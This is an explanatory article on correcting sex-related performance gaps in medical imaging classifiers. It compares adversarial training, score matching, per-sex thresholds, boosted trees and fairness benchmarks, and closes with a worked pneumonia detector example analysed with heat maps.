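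Developers usually do this with a gradient reversal layer between the features and the sex output. The layer passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradients by −λ on their way back to the filters. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the layer, and Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) developed the method further in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. They wanted networks trained on one kind of image to work on another. Later researchers applied the same method to the patient's sex instead of the kind of image.

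The method assumes that the network's use of sex causes the gap, and it creates a new problem when disease rates differ between men and women. If z contained no trace of sex, the network would have to flag the same share of men and women. If it flagged 15% of each in the example, it would miss at least a quarter of the sick men and give a false alarm to at least 5.6% of the healthy women, however clear the images were. Conditional versions avoid this by comparing sick men with sick women and healthy men with healthy women. Zong and colleagues include one such version, CFair, in their comparison. Any version can also fail if the sex output is too weak to detect signs of sex that the disease output still uses.

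*Fair Lung Disease Diagnosis from Chest CT* (Parikh and Feragen, 2026) describes a network that classifies chest CT scans as healthy, COVID-19 or one of two kinds of lung cancer. The network computes features for up to 32 slices of each scan and averages them, learning which slices to weight most. A gradient reversal layer trains it to make the patient's sex harder to predict from that average. Only 18 of the 889 scans in the dataset are of women with squamous cell carcinoma, one of the two cancers, so the researchers also show the network these scans more often.

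Parikh and Feragen divided the data into five parts and tested on each in turn. The average F1 score over the four diagnoses was 0.679 in men and 0.691 in women. They conclude that gradient reversal closed the gap, but they give no figures for the network without it. The gap also varied widely between the five tests, from 0.109 in favour of men to 0.144 in favour of women. Each part had only three or four women with squamous cell carcinoma, the hardest diagnosis, so a few patients could shift the result considerably.

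### Matching men's and women's scores

Instead of training a second output, a developer can add a penalty when the scores of men and women differ. A simple version compares average scores separately among sick and healthy patients:

total loss = disease loss + λ × [(average for sick men − average for sick women)² + (average for healthy men − average for healthy women)²]

If sick men score 0.70 on average and sick women 0.55, the first squared difference is 0.0225. Other versions compare the whole distribution of scores, so they also penalize a difference in spread between two groups with the same average.

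The method assumes that sick men and sick women should receive similar scores. A theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues shows that equal average scores for these two groups conflict with calibration when disease rates differ between the sexes, unless prediction is perfect. In practice, a random batch of 32 images from the example would also contain only about one sick woman, so the penalty would depend largely on her score, though balanced batches would help.

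Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fairness of Automated Chest X-ray Diagnosis by Contrastive Learning*, matched features between the sexes rather than scores. Before training the network to diagnose, they trained it to give similar feature vectors to a sick man and a sick woman, and different ones to a sick man and a healthy man. They compared this with other methods for detecting COVID-19 in one dataset and any abnormality in the NIH images. The AUROC for each sex compares sick patients of that sex with healthy patients of both sexes.

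| Method | COVID-19, men | COVID-19, women | NIH, men | NIH, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.822 | 0.810 | 0.732 | 0.740 |
| Group balancing | 0.816 | 0.805 | 0.726 | 0.740 |
| Adversarial training | 0.819 | 0.791 | 0.700 | 0.726 |
| Matched features | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.736 | 0.732 |

Matching features almost closed the gap on both datasets, but on the COVID-19 images it did so by lowering men's AUROC with no gain for women. Adversarial training widened the gap on both datasets and lowered every AUROC. (The article's abstract mistakenly lists the gaps of standard training as those of the new method.)

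The original gaps were only about 0.01, and the test sets contain many images from the same patients, so chance could produce gaps of that size. Lin and colleagues report much narrower margins of error, but these seem to describe the average of 200 resamples rather than the uncertainty in the gap. The drop in men's NIH results from 0.732 to 0.700 after adversarial training is harder to attribute to chance.

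### Separate outputs and separate features

If a developer suspects that the same feature means different things in men and women, the network can have shared filters but a separate set of final weights for each sex. Each set is trained only on its own group, and the hospital must know a patient's sex to choose the right one. In the example, the women's set would have up to 2,048 weights to learn from only 300 images of sick women, and it could easily fit peculiarities of those images. Separate weights also can't recover a sign of disease that the shared filters have discarded.

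Disentanglement is meant to split the features into one part for disease and another for sex. The network predicts disease from the first part only, and a penalty keeps the two parts from overlapping. Zong and colleagues include a method that requires the two parts to be at right angles. In the earlier toy example with four patients, the sex output had weights (1, −1) and disease output A had weights (1, 1). Multiplying matching weights and adding the products gives 1 − 1 = 0, so these outputs are at right angles. Disease output B, with weights (0.5, 1.5), gives 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so it is not at right angles to the sex output, and it scored men higher than equally sick women.

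Keeping the disease features at right angles to the sex features rules out only a linear overlap between them, so the disease features could still reveal sex through a more complicated pattern. And if doctors need to know a patient's sex to interpret a feature, such as the size of the heart, separating the two may discard useful information.

### A threshold for each sex

The simplest change to a finished network is to use different thresholds for men and women. The developer takes images that the network hasn't trained on, calculates sensitivity and specificity in each sex at many thresholds, and picks a pair of thresholds, one for each sex, that meets the chosen standard.

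| Group and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Men at 0.50 | 80% | 90% |
| Women at 0.50 | 70% | 90% |
| Women at 0.40 | 80% | 82% |

Lowering the women's threshold to 0.40 equalises sensitivity between women and men. Among 1,000 women, of whom 100 are sick, the lower threshold finds 10 more cases and adds 72 false alarms. It can't also give women the men's specificity, because the network is worse at separating sick women from healthy ones. To meet equalized odds, which requires both sensitivity and specificity to match, the developer would have to make the predictions for men worse, for example by changing some predictions at random, as the method of Hardt and colleagues allows.

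A related method, reject option classification, changes only uncertain predictions. Lee and colleagues describe it as relabelling patients with scores near 0.5 according to their group. If the network flags women with scores between 0.4 and 0.6 and clears men in the same range, the result is the same as using a threshold of 0.4 for women and 0.6 for men.

Separate thresholds make most sense when the scores are calibrated differently in men and women, because doctors can then act at the same level of risk in both. Recalibrating the scores for each sex also allows this and is easier for doctors to understand. If the scores are already calibrated for both sexes, separate thresholds lead doctors to treat men and women differently even when their risk is the same.

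Choosing the thresholds takes a lot of data. If the hospital sets aside 1,000 typical images for this, only 30 will be of sick women, and a measured sensitivity of 80% will be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. The hospital must also choose the thresholds again when its patients or equipment change.

### Replacing the last layer with boosted trees

Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, kept a DenseNet-121's filters and replaced its final layer with XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether one of them exceeds 0.7. The first tree makes a rough prediction, and each later tree is built to correct the errors that remain. If the network gives several sick women low scores, the next tree can use features they share to raise the scores of similar patients.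 The final version used 150 trees and added only 5% of each tree's correction, to limit each tree's influence.

The method assumes that the features already contain what the network needs to diagnose women and that the last layer uses them badly. Its main attraction is that it takes little computation, as the team estimate that they retrained only about 20,000 of the network's roughly 8 million parameters. But trees that concentrate on errors may also learn from wrong labels, and they can't restore information that the filters have lost.

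Mottez and colleagues trained on CheXpert and tested externally on MIMIC-CXR, using four conditions. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high if a network finds most cases with few false alarms. Before correction, the average difference in AUPRC between the sexes was 1.6 points out of 100, compared with 4.1 for age and 8.7 for race. They report that boosted trees reduced all three differences, and that the reductions were largest when the trees were combined with active learning, which repeatedly adds the images the model is least certain about. They show the corrected sex gap only in graphs.

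The trees may explain only part of the improvement. A new linear output also reduced the gaps between sexes and age groups, which suggests that much of the benefit came from retraining the last layer. The team also chose the settings using a score that subtracted the gaps from overall performance, which favoured small gaps. AUPRC is a doubtful basis for comparing groups because it tends to be higher where a disease is more common, even if the network separates sick and healthy patients equally well.

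### Whether to tell the network the patient's sex

The methods above mostly try to reduce the influence of sex, but a developer could also provide it openly. The simplest way is to add a term to the final sum that applies only to women. If the image features contained no information about sex, the best value for this term in the example would follow from the disease rates:

log(0.10 / 0.90) − log(0.20 / 0.80) = −0.81

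An image that implies a risk of 50% in a man would then imply 31% in a woman. This improves calibration if the disease rates are right, but leaves the AUROC within each sex unchanged. At a single threshold, the network also misses more sick women, as in the earlier calculation for "No Finding". A more complex model can learn that a feature means something different in each sex, which could improve AUROC.

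One argument for giving a network the patient's sex is that chest X-ray networks can infer it anyway. Withholding it therefore doesn't prevent a network from using it, and makes that use harder to see. A hospital can inspect an explicit term of −0.81 and change it if its own patients have different disease rates, but it can't easily do so when the same adjustment is spread over thousands of filter weights.

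The strongest objection to an explicit term for sex is that, if the labels underdiagnose women, the scores would too. Even a correct term can do harm when the model is used at another hospital. If men and women there have the disease equally often, a woman with a true risk of 50% would receive a score of 31%. Recorded sex may also be missing, and for transgender and intersex patients it may not indicate the anatomy or hormone levels that matter for the diagnosis.

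For a disease like fluid around the lungs, whose signs are probably much the same in both sexes, giving the network the patient's sex seems worthwhile only if it improves the results. A developer can test this by training the network with and without that information, then comparing calibration and missed disease in each sex at another hospital. The benefit may disappear there if it comes only from differences in disease rates between the sexes, but it is more likely to last if knowing the patient's sex helps the network interpret the image itself.

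## What happened when the methods were compared on equal terms

A team that proposes a correction usually chooses the datasets, tunes the rival methods and decides which network's results to report. Zong and colleagues checked how that last choice was made in 17 earlier papers. Five papers stated no rule, one reported the best test result for each measure separately, and the others used various rules. A method can therefore come out ahead because its inventors tuned it more carefully or picked a flattering result. Benchmarks reduce this problem by giving every method the same images, network design and selection rule.

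### Corrections against simple balancing

Zhang and colleagues ran the first such benchmark for medical images. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert to recognise "No Finding", pneumothorax and fractures, and measured performance by sex, age and race. They compared seven corrections with standard training, group balancing and a separate network for each group. Four of the corrections push a network towards equalized odds, for example by adversarial training or by matching the groups' scores. The other three are meant to help the worst-served group. One is GroupDRO, and the other two focus on images the network gets wrong, without taking account of group membership.

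For every method, the team kept the settings that gave the highest AUROC in the worst-served group on validation images. No correction did significantly better than group balancing for the worst-served group on any measure. The two methods that focus on mistakes produced less accurate and less well calibrated networks. Label errors may be part of the reason. The team's radiologist disagreed with about a third of the "No Finding" labels, so some of the apparent mistakes these methods emphasise were probably correct answers.

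Group balancing sometimes did better than standard training, especially in AUROC. But balancing by sex is almost the same as standard training on MIMIC-CXR. Women's images make up 47.8% of that dataset, so balancing gives each woman's image a weight of 1.05 and each man's 0.96. The weights differ more on CheXpert, at 1.23 for women and 0.84 for men.

The margins of error come from resampling images rather than patients, which tends to make them too narrow. Narrow margins make it easier to conclude that one method is best, but the results still didn't support that conclusion.

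### What happens as the penalty grows

Three of the corrections add a penalty to the loss, with a weight λ that the developer chooses. Zhang and colleagues raised λ step by step for the "No Finding" label on MIMIC-CXR, with race as the patient attribute. At λ = 0, all three methods are the same as group balancing. At large values, the gaps in sensitivity and specificity disappeared, so the networks achieved equalized odds. But no measure improved for any group without another getting worse. Whenever sensitivity rose, specificity fell. At the large values, AUROC also dropped considerably and calibration was much worse.

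A small calculation shows why this can happen. About 40% of the MIMIC-CXR images are labeled "No Finding". A useless network that gives every patient a score of 0.40 has a cross-entropy loss of 0.67 but a penalty of zero, because all groups have the same scores. Suppose a useful network has a loss of 0.45 and a penalty of 0.0225, the value in the earlier example of score matching.

| λ | Total loss, useful network | Total loss, useless network |
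|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Once λ is above about 10, the useless network has the lower total. In practice, training can also end at an intermediate network, whose scores for sick and healthy patients have moved closer together. Diagnosing the worse-served group more accurately would be a better way to reduce the total, but training already rewards that without a penalty, so if the network could easily have learned to do it, it probably would have done so at λ = 0.

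The choice of λ also depends on how the developer selects the final network. When the team selected the network with the highest AUROC in the worst-served group, they ended up with small penalties, and the gaps in sensitivity and specificity remained.

### Levelling down

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found the same pattern in photographs of faces. They applied existing corrections to CelebA, the celebrity photographs on which GroupDRO had done well, and compared the results for men and women. The corrections lowered accuracy for both sexes, and more for the better-served one, yet the usual measures of fairness improved.

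Their explanation starts from the fact that large networks can fit their training images almost perfectly. Suppose a network is wrong on 0.1% of its training images in both sexes, but on 10% of new images of men and 15% of new images of women. The gap of 5 percentage points comes entirely from the network generalising less well to women. A penalty calculated on the training images has almost no gap to correct. It can still disturb training and make the network worse, which may narrow the gap.

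This explanation probably applies only partly to chest X-rays. Zhang's team stopped training when results on the validation images stopped improving, which usually happens before a network has memorised its training set. Zietlow's argument also assumes that the labels contain no noise, but X-ray labels contain a lot.

More varied training images helped the worst-served group. Zietlow and colleagues generated new faces by blending similar ones, and used held-out photographs to find which group needed them most. With four groups, defined by sex and by the attribute to be recognised, accuracy in the worst group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. This is a trade-off rather than levelling down, because the worst-served group gained accuracy.

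### Whether levelling down is ever acceptable in medicine

When diagnosing one patient takes nothing from another, lowering sensitivity in men from 90% to 80% to match women leaves 10 more sick men in every 100 undiagnosed and helps no women. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that this harm is arbitrary, particularly in medicine, where accuracy is valuable in itself. They add that lowering performance in this way shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected and wastes an opportunity to improve care for disadvantaged groups. It also conflicts with several theories of justice, including those that give priority to the worst off and those that require everyone to have enough.

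Zhang and colleagues also raise a clinical objection. Guidelines often tell doctors to act when a patient's risk exceeds a certain level. Forcing a model to satisfy equalized odds worsens the calibration of its scores, so doctors who follow the guideline will in effect use different thresholds for different groups.

The argument for accepting a loss is stronger when patients compete for a limited resource. Suppose 10 men and 10 women need an urgent scan, and the network detects 9 of the men and 6 of the women. If the hospital has only 10 places and fills them at random from the patients flagged, it will scan 6 men and 4 women on average. If sensitivity in men is lowered so that the network detects only 6 of them, the hospital will scan 5 men and 5 women on average. The total is the same, but women get a fairer share. If there are 20 places, every flagged patient gets a scan, so the same change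 leaves 3 men without one and helps nobody.

Even with 10 places, the hospital would do better to improve detection in women. The first case is arguably not the kind of levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise, since they object to losses in one group that bring no improvement in another. They don't rule out levelling down entirely, but they think it can rarely be justified in practice, because researchers don't collect the necessary evidence about harms and benefits.

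They propose minimum standards instead, for example a sensitivity of at least 85% in every group. A network with 90% sensitivity in men and 80% in women would then have to improve for women without having to get worse for men. The developer might meet the standard by lowering the threshold for women, which would cause more false alarms, so the standards would also need a minimum specificity.

Some gaps may not need correcting. Zhang and colleagues give the example of older patients, whose other illnesses can make an X-ray harder to interpret. Forcing a network to perform equally well across age groups could leave everyone worse off. They also note that a developer can always take the network that works best for the worst-served group and equalize it later by degrading its performance for the others. Starting with an equal network and making it good is much harder.

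### Eleven methods on ten datasets

The results on chest X-rays might not hold for other kinds of images, so Zong and colleagues tested eleven methods, including standard training, on ten datasets of X-rays, skin photographs, retinal images, and CT and MRI scans. They trained over 7,000 networks, all with the small ResNet-18 design, and tried 20 settings for each method on every combination of dataset and patient attribute.

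SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many steps of training, had the best average rank. It doesn't use information about sex or any other attribute. It is meant to produce a network that still works when its images or weights change slightly. The next table gives the AUROC in the worse-served sex for five of the methods.

| Dataset | Images or scans | Standard training | Group balancing | Adversarial (LAFTR) | GroupDRO | SWAD |
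|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 370,955 | 0.856 | 0.853 | 0.854 | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| CheXpert | 222,793 | 0.881 | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.887 |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 9,948 | 0.831 | 0.850 | 0.860 | 0.859 | 0.911 |
| OL3I (abdominal CT, risk of heart disease) | 8,139 | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.617 | 0.614 | 0.642 |
| ADNI (brain MRI) | 550 | 0.785 | 0.885 | 0.819 | 0.907 | 0.882 |
| PAPILA (retina) | 420 | 0.780 | 0.646 | 0.703 | 0.792 | 0.667 |
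| COVID-CT-MD (lung CT) | 308 | 0.753 | 0.662 | 0.726 | 0.671 | 0.749 |

The choice of method hardly mattered on the two large X-ray collections. On the small datasets, the differences between methods were large but inconsistent. Group balancing, for example, gained 0.10 on the brain scans and lost 0.13 on the retina images. Much of this variation is probably due to chance, as the PAPILA test set had about 84 images, only about 17 of which showed glaucoma.

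Group balancing also ranked slightly below standard training on average, so it isn't a dependable correction either. No other method beat it in Zhang's benchmark, but it may still achieve little.

Zong and colleagues found that no method was significantly better than standard training, either on the original datasets or in external tests. They suggest that each correction addresses one cause of bias, while real datasets have several. SWAD may have done well because it makes no assumption about the cause.

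### What a rank test can miss

To combine results from different datasets, the team ranked the eleven methods from 1 (best) to 11 in every comparison and averaged the ranks. They first used a Friedman test to check whether the averages differed more than chance would allow, then a Nemenyi test to compare pairs of methods. In the Nemenyi test, two methods differ significantly only if their average ranks are further apart than

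critical difference = q · √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

Here k is the number of methods, N is the number of comparisons, and q is a constant that grows with k. For eleven methods at the usual 5% level, q is about 3.22. The published table has 18 comparisons, each a combination of dataset and patient attribute, so the critical difference is about 3.6.

| Test | Comparisons | SWAD, average rank | Standard training, average rank | Difference | Difference needed |
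|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 18 | 2.79 | 5.12 | 2.33 | 3.6 |
| External | 8 | 1.75 | 3.88 | 2.13 | 5.3 |

These ranks are for AUROC in the worst-served group. In the external tests, standard training had an average rank of 3.88. Even a method that ranked first in all eight tests would have beaten it by only 2.88, well below the 5.3 needed for significance. The lack of a significant improvement in these tests was therefore unavoidable, and it is weak evidence about whether SWAD works.

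Ranks also don't show the size of an improvement. With patients grouped by sex, SWAD came first among the eleven methods on both HAM10000 and CheXpert, so the two results count equally, although it gained 0.080 over standard training on one and 0.007 on the other.

SWAD looks better when it is compared only with standard training. It had the higher AUROC in the worst-served group in 14 of the 18 comparisons on the original datasets. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. But this calculation doesn't account for SWAD being chosen as the best of ten alternatives after the results were known. It also treats the comparisons as independent, although CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR each appear three times. SWAD is promising, but three of its four losses were in comparisons by sex, so its record there is weaker than its overall record.

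SWAD also didn't narrow the gaps. On that measure it ranked slightly below standard training, because it often helped the better-served group as much or more.

### Choosing among trained networks

In *MEDFAIR*, simply changing the rule for choosing which trained version to keep did make a significant difference. Developers usually keep the one with the best overall performance, which tends to favour the majority group.

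Zong and colleagues compared this habit with two other rules, using networks trained the standard way. Their worst-group rule first discards any network that another network matches or beats in every group and beats in at least one. From the rest, it picks the network with the highest AUROC in its worst-served group. The other rule picks the network closest to a hypothetical one that has, for each group, the best AUROC any network achieved.

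| Selection rule | Average rank, AUROC in worst-served group | Average rank, overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Best overall performance | 2.53 | 1.56 |
| Closest to the ideal | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| Best for the worst-served group | 1.49 | 2.29 |

For the worst-served group, the difference between the first and last rules was significant. The loss in overall AUROC was not significant, but it may be real, because the two rules' average ranks differed by 0.73, just below the critical difference of about 0.78 for three rules and 18 comparisons.

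In the comparisons by sex, the worst-group rule raised the AUROC of the worse-served sex on six of the seven datasets. The gain was only 0.006 on CheXpert and 0.002 on MIMIC-CXR, but 0.059 on COVID-CT-MD, where the test set had only about 60 scans. On HAM10000 the AUROC fell by 0.010. This can happen because the rule relies on the validation images, and the models may rank differently on a different set of patients.

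Changing the selection rule adds almost no work, since developers train many versions anyway. But the validation set must include enough sick patients of each sex, and Yang's team found that models chosen for the smallest gap at one hospital did not reliably have small gaps at another. Zong's rule is based on the level of performance rather than the gap, so that finding is not direct evidence against it.

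Zong's team used the same rule when comparing the eleven methods. Their standard training, which no correction significantly beat, was therefore already a better version than most developers would use.

### Foundation models

*FairMedFM* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to 20 foundation models and 17 datasets, nine for diagnosis and eight for outlining organs or lesions. Across the diagnostic tasks, the difference in AUROC between the sexes averaged more than 0.05. Its direction depended more on the dataset than on the model. Most models did better on women in MIMIC-CXR and better on men in two collections of eye images. This fits the Danish finding that gaps in pneumothorax detection depended on the test data.

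The team tested three corrections on MIMIC-CXR, HAM10000 and a collection of eye images, combining them with two ways of adapting a foundation model. The simpler way trains only a new output layer. The other, LoRA, also adjusts the model's internal calculations by adding a small number of weights. The table gives the average AUROC over the three datasets.

| Training | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
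| New output only | 0.755 | 0.760 |
| LoRA | 0.833 | 0.813 |
| LoRA with group balancing | 0.843 | 0.825 |
| LoRA with GroupDRO | 0.800 | 0.787 |
| LoRA with adversarial training | 0.801 | 0.807 |

Adversarial training levelled down, reducing the gap from 0.020 to 0.006 by lowering the AUROC for both sexes. Group balancing raised the AUROC for both sexes and left the gap almost unchanged. Switching from a new output to LoRA widened the gap, but it helped the worse-served sex far more than any correction did. A developer who compared only the gaps would have chosen the weakest method in the table.

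Group balancing produced an average gain of about 0.01 across three datasets, which is small given that the average has no margin of error. Balancing also increased the difference in calibration between the sexes. When the network was given only a new output layer, balancing raised the AUROC slightly in women and lowered it in men.

### Recent benchmarks and a method that won

The method with the most favourable recent result was not designed for fairness. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared a range of corrections on seven datasets. They first tuned standard training carefully and found that the choice of optimiser, learning rate and pretrained weights affected fairness more than batch size or network depth. A correction passed their test if it gave both groups better results than this tuned network did.

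Most corrections failed on most datasets. GroupDRO passed on one of the seven test sets and group balancing on two. RandAugment did best, passing on all seven. It applies random changes to the training images, such as rotations and shifts in contrast. A method called DFR passed on all seven validation sets but on only two test sets, which shows that a correction can appear harmless until it is tried on new images.

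The seven-out-of-seven result is weaker evidence for medicine than it appears, because only two of the datasets are medical, both consist of skin images, and neither comparison is by sex. On Fitzpatrick17k, RandAugment raised the AUROC of the worse-served skin-type group from 0.884 to 0.902. On HAM10000, which compared younger and older patients, the worse-served group stayed at 0.847 and the gap between groups grew from 0.041 to 0.050. The gap widened on five of the seven datasets, although Tan and colleagues describe the method as consistently improving equality between groups. RandAugment's advantage is that it tends to improve results for everyone.

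The comparison also slightly favours the corrections, because the team chose the standard network first and then searched each correction's networks for one that beat it in both groups. Even so, most corrections did not benefit from this.

*Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) applied the correction earlier, in the network that reconstructs an image from the scanner's data. An equalized odds constraint there improved fairness between the sexes by a median of 16.5%. The researchers call the improvements modest compared with the original bias, and the effect varied with the disease and the patient attribute.

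### Is there a systematic method?

These benchmarks alone include more than twenty methods for correcting a sex gap, and several of the teams have published code for running them. The claim that no systematic method exists is therefore false if it means that there are no methods.

Researchers have not agreed on how to test whether a method works, so they can accept the same results and still reach different conclusions. Xu and colleagues complain that researchers use different fairness measures, datasets and training procedures. The benchmarks also differ. RandAugment passes a test that requires both groups to improve, but on most of Tan's datasets it would fail one that requires the gap between them to shrink. Adversarial training in Jin's study would pass the second test and fail the first.

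The evidence best supports the claim that no correction has worked reliably across datasets. Specialised corrections failed to beat simpler methods in Zhang's X-ray benchmark, on Zong's ten datasets and on most of Tan's datasets. But the rank tests were too weak to rule out a useful effect, and much of the evidence concerns age or race rather than sex. The approaches with the best records are general: tuning carefully, varying the training images, averaging weights and choosing the network that does best for its worst-served group.

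A correction could also work well for one cause of bias but look unreliable in these averages. For example, if group balancing helps only when one sex is scarce in the training data, it will show little benefit on a benchmark where most gaps have other causes. Tan's team did not try to identify the source of bias in each dataset, and Zong's team considers it difficult or even impossible to separate the sources. To find out, researchers would have to create gaps with known causes, as Larrazabal's team did by varying the share of women, and test whether the matching correction removes them.

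## A pneumonia detector before and after correction

In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026) corrected a single pneumonia detector with group balancing and adversarial training. Their figures are detailed enough to count how many patients the correction helped or harmed, which benchmark averages over many networks don't show. The correction narrowed the gap between the sexes in false alarms but widened the gap in detected disease.

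### How the team built and tested the detector

The 26,684 X-rays came from a 2018 competition of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which had selected them from the NIH collection. Pneumothorax networks have shown large sex gaps on NIH images. Experts had checked the pneumonia labels in the RSNA set, so mistakes by labeling software are a less likely cause of any sex gap there. Of the training images, 57% were of men.

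Haupt and colleagues set aside 1,000 images for testing, 250 with pneumonia and 250 without for each sex, and kept these patients out of the training data. The patients without pneumonia could have had other lung diseases.

The team trained five InceptionV3 networks from different random starting points and averaged their scores for each patient. They used the same threshold for both sexes, 0.462, which gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on validation images.

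The corrected detector had the same design, training schedule and starting points as the uncorrected one. Every training batch contained equal numbers of men and women with and without pneumonia. The strength of the adversarial training, λ, rose from 0 to 0.45 over the first ten passes of the final training stage. The threshold, chosen by the same rule, was 0.425.

### Counting the patients

| | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
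|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, found | 205 | 215 | 200 | 201 |
| Pneumonia, missed | 45 | 35 | 50 | 49 |
| No pneumonia, flagged | 55 | 63 | 73 | 69 |
| No pneumonia, cleared | 195 | 187 | 177 | 181 |
| Correct results out of 500 | 400 | 402 | 377 | 382 |
| AUROC | 0.882 | 0.878 | 0.837 | 0.851 |

Before the correction, 18 more women than men had a false alarm. Afterwards the difference was 6. The number of women with a false alarm fell by 4, while the number of men rose by 8, from 55 to 63. If the men's number had stayed at 55, the difference would have been 14.

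The gap between men and women in detected pneumonia grew from 5 patients to 14, because the corrected detector found ten more men with the disease but only one more woman. Men gained detections as well as false alarms, so the correction didn't simply level down. The number of men flagged rose from 260 to 278, while the number of women flagged fell from 273 to 270. Men's AUROC hardly changed, so the detector seems to rank men about as well as before but flag more of them.

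The correction looks better when measured by AUROC. The sex gap in AUROC fell from 0.045 to 0.026, and about three quarters of that drop came from a higher AUROC in women. The Brier score, on which lower is better, also improved in women, from 0.170 to 0.163, and was almost unchanged in men (0.140 and 0.142). Still, the number of correct results rose by only five in women and two in men.

### Is the improvement established?

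The 95% confidence interval for the AUROC gap ran from 0.002 to 0.091 before the correction and from −0.018 to 0.069 afterwards. Only the first interval excludes zero, but the two overlap for most of their length, and this difference does not establish that the correction removed a real gap. Judging that requires the uncertainty in the change itself, −0.019, for which Haupt and colleagues give no interval.

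Their other results allow a rough estimate. The correction changed the overall AUROC by 0.005, with a margin of error of about 0.010 either way. Each sex supplies half the test patients, which makes the margin for one sex about √2 times as large. Comparing the changes in two separate groups multiplies it by √2 again:

margin for the change in the gap ≈ 0.010 × √2 × √2 = 0.020

The same calculation works for sensitivity and specificity.

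| Difference between the sexes | Before | After | Change | Estimated margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.045 | 0.026 | −0.019 | ±0.020 |
| False alarms per 250 (women minus men) | 18 | 6 | −12 | ±13 |
| Cases found per 250 (men minus women) | 5 | 14 | +9 | ±13 |

None of the three changes is statistically significant, although the first two come close. The correction probably narrowed the gaps in AUROC and false alarms, but chance could explain the results. The evidence that it widened the gap in detection is weaker. These margins of error account only for the choice of test patients, and would be wider if they also accounted for retraining the networks or testing them at another hospital.

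Even the original sex gap is barely established. The intervals for the sex difference in AUROC, specificity and the Brier score barely exclude zero, and those for sensitivity, balanced accuracy and the area under the precision-recall curve include it. All of these intervals come from the same 1,000 images. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that the gap may be specific to the RSNA data and call for tests at several other hospitals.

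### The two methods used alone

The team also trained versions with only one of the two methods.

| Training | AUROC gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 0.045 | 0.002 to 0.091 |
| Group balancing | 0.027 | −0.018 to 0.073 |
| Adversarial training | 0.003 | −0.044 to 0.049 |
| Both | 0.026 | −0.018 to 0.069 |

The last row casts doubt on Haupt and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training was the main reason the gap shrank. Adding adversarial training to group balancing reduced the gap by only 0.001, and adding group balancing to adversarial training widened it by 0.023. The intervals overlap so much that the three corrected versions may not differ.

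Adversarial training alone nearly equalized AUROC between men and women, but it also lowered AUROC for men. Its overall AUROC was at most 0.864, the value for the combined version, which had the highest. In this test set, the overall AUROC is close to the average of the values for men and women, so a gap of 0.003 puts men's AUROC at about 0.866 or lower, compared with 0.882 before. Men's AUROC therefore fell by at least 0.016, while women's may have risen by up to about 0.026.

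Haupt and colleagues suggest that the shortage of women in the training data contributed to women's extra false alarms. But the data were 43% women, so balancing by sex alone would give each woman's image a weight of only 1.16 and each man's 0.88. The researchers' sampling also made pneumonia equally common in both sexes, which may have mattered more than the number of women.

### Heat maps of the lungs

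To look for a cause, the team examined which parts of the X-rays influenced the uncorrected detector. They used a method that *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced for making heat maps of a network's evidence. The last filters of InceptionV3 produce a grid of 8 by 8 positions with 2,048 numbers at each. For every filter k, Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score for a diagnosis responds to a small increase in the filter's output, averaged over the grid. This average, α, becomes the filter's weight:

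heat at a position = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + α₂₀₄₈A₂₀₄₈)

Here A is each filter's output at that position. A computer then enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray. Haupt and colleagues made each map for the class the detector predicted, so when the prediction was "no pneumonia", the map shows support for "no pneumonia".

Next they used other networks to outline the lungs, had a doctor check the outlines, and calculated the share of the heat that fell inside them.

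| Patients | Men | Women | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.7% | 60.8% | 3.9 (1.6 to 6.4) |
| Pneumonia, found | 61.8% | 58.3% | 3.5 (−1.2 to 8.2) |
| Pneumonia, missed | 62.8% | 60.6% | 2.2 (−2.7 to 7.1) |
| No pneumonia, flagged | 48.9% | 42.0% | 6.9 (−1.6 to 15.3) |
| No pneumonia, cleared | 71.5% | 68.1% | 3.3 (0.7 to 6.1) |

The share was lowest in women with false alarms, so the detector might be using something outside the lungs as a shortcut. Haupt and colleagues mention breast shadows, other soft tissue, body build and the edges of the image, but present this as a hypothesis because they did not test any of these features. They also had no information about breast implants or breast surgery, which could affect both the images and the heat maps.

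The table supports the hypothesis only weakly. Among false alarms, the difference between men and women could be due to chance. The sexes differ clearly only among patients whom the detector correctly cleared, so the difference in heat is not specific to errors. Women had more false alarms, which had low shares in both sexes, so giving women the same mix of outcomes as men would raise their overall share by about one percentage point.

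### Smaller lungs and blurred maps

Lung size could account for much of the rest. According to *Sex matters*, a review of sex differences relevant to computer models of the body, men's lungs are about 10 to 12% larger than women's. If the lungs fill less of a woman's X-ray, less of the heat will fall inside them even when it is spread evenly over the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, correct for this by dividing by area:

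enrichment = share of heat inside a region / share of the image that the region covers

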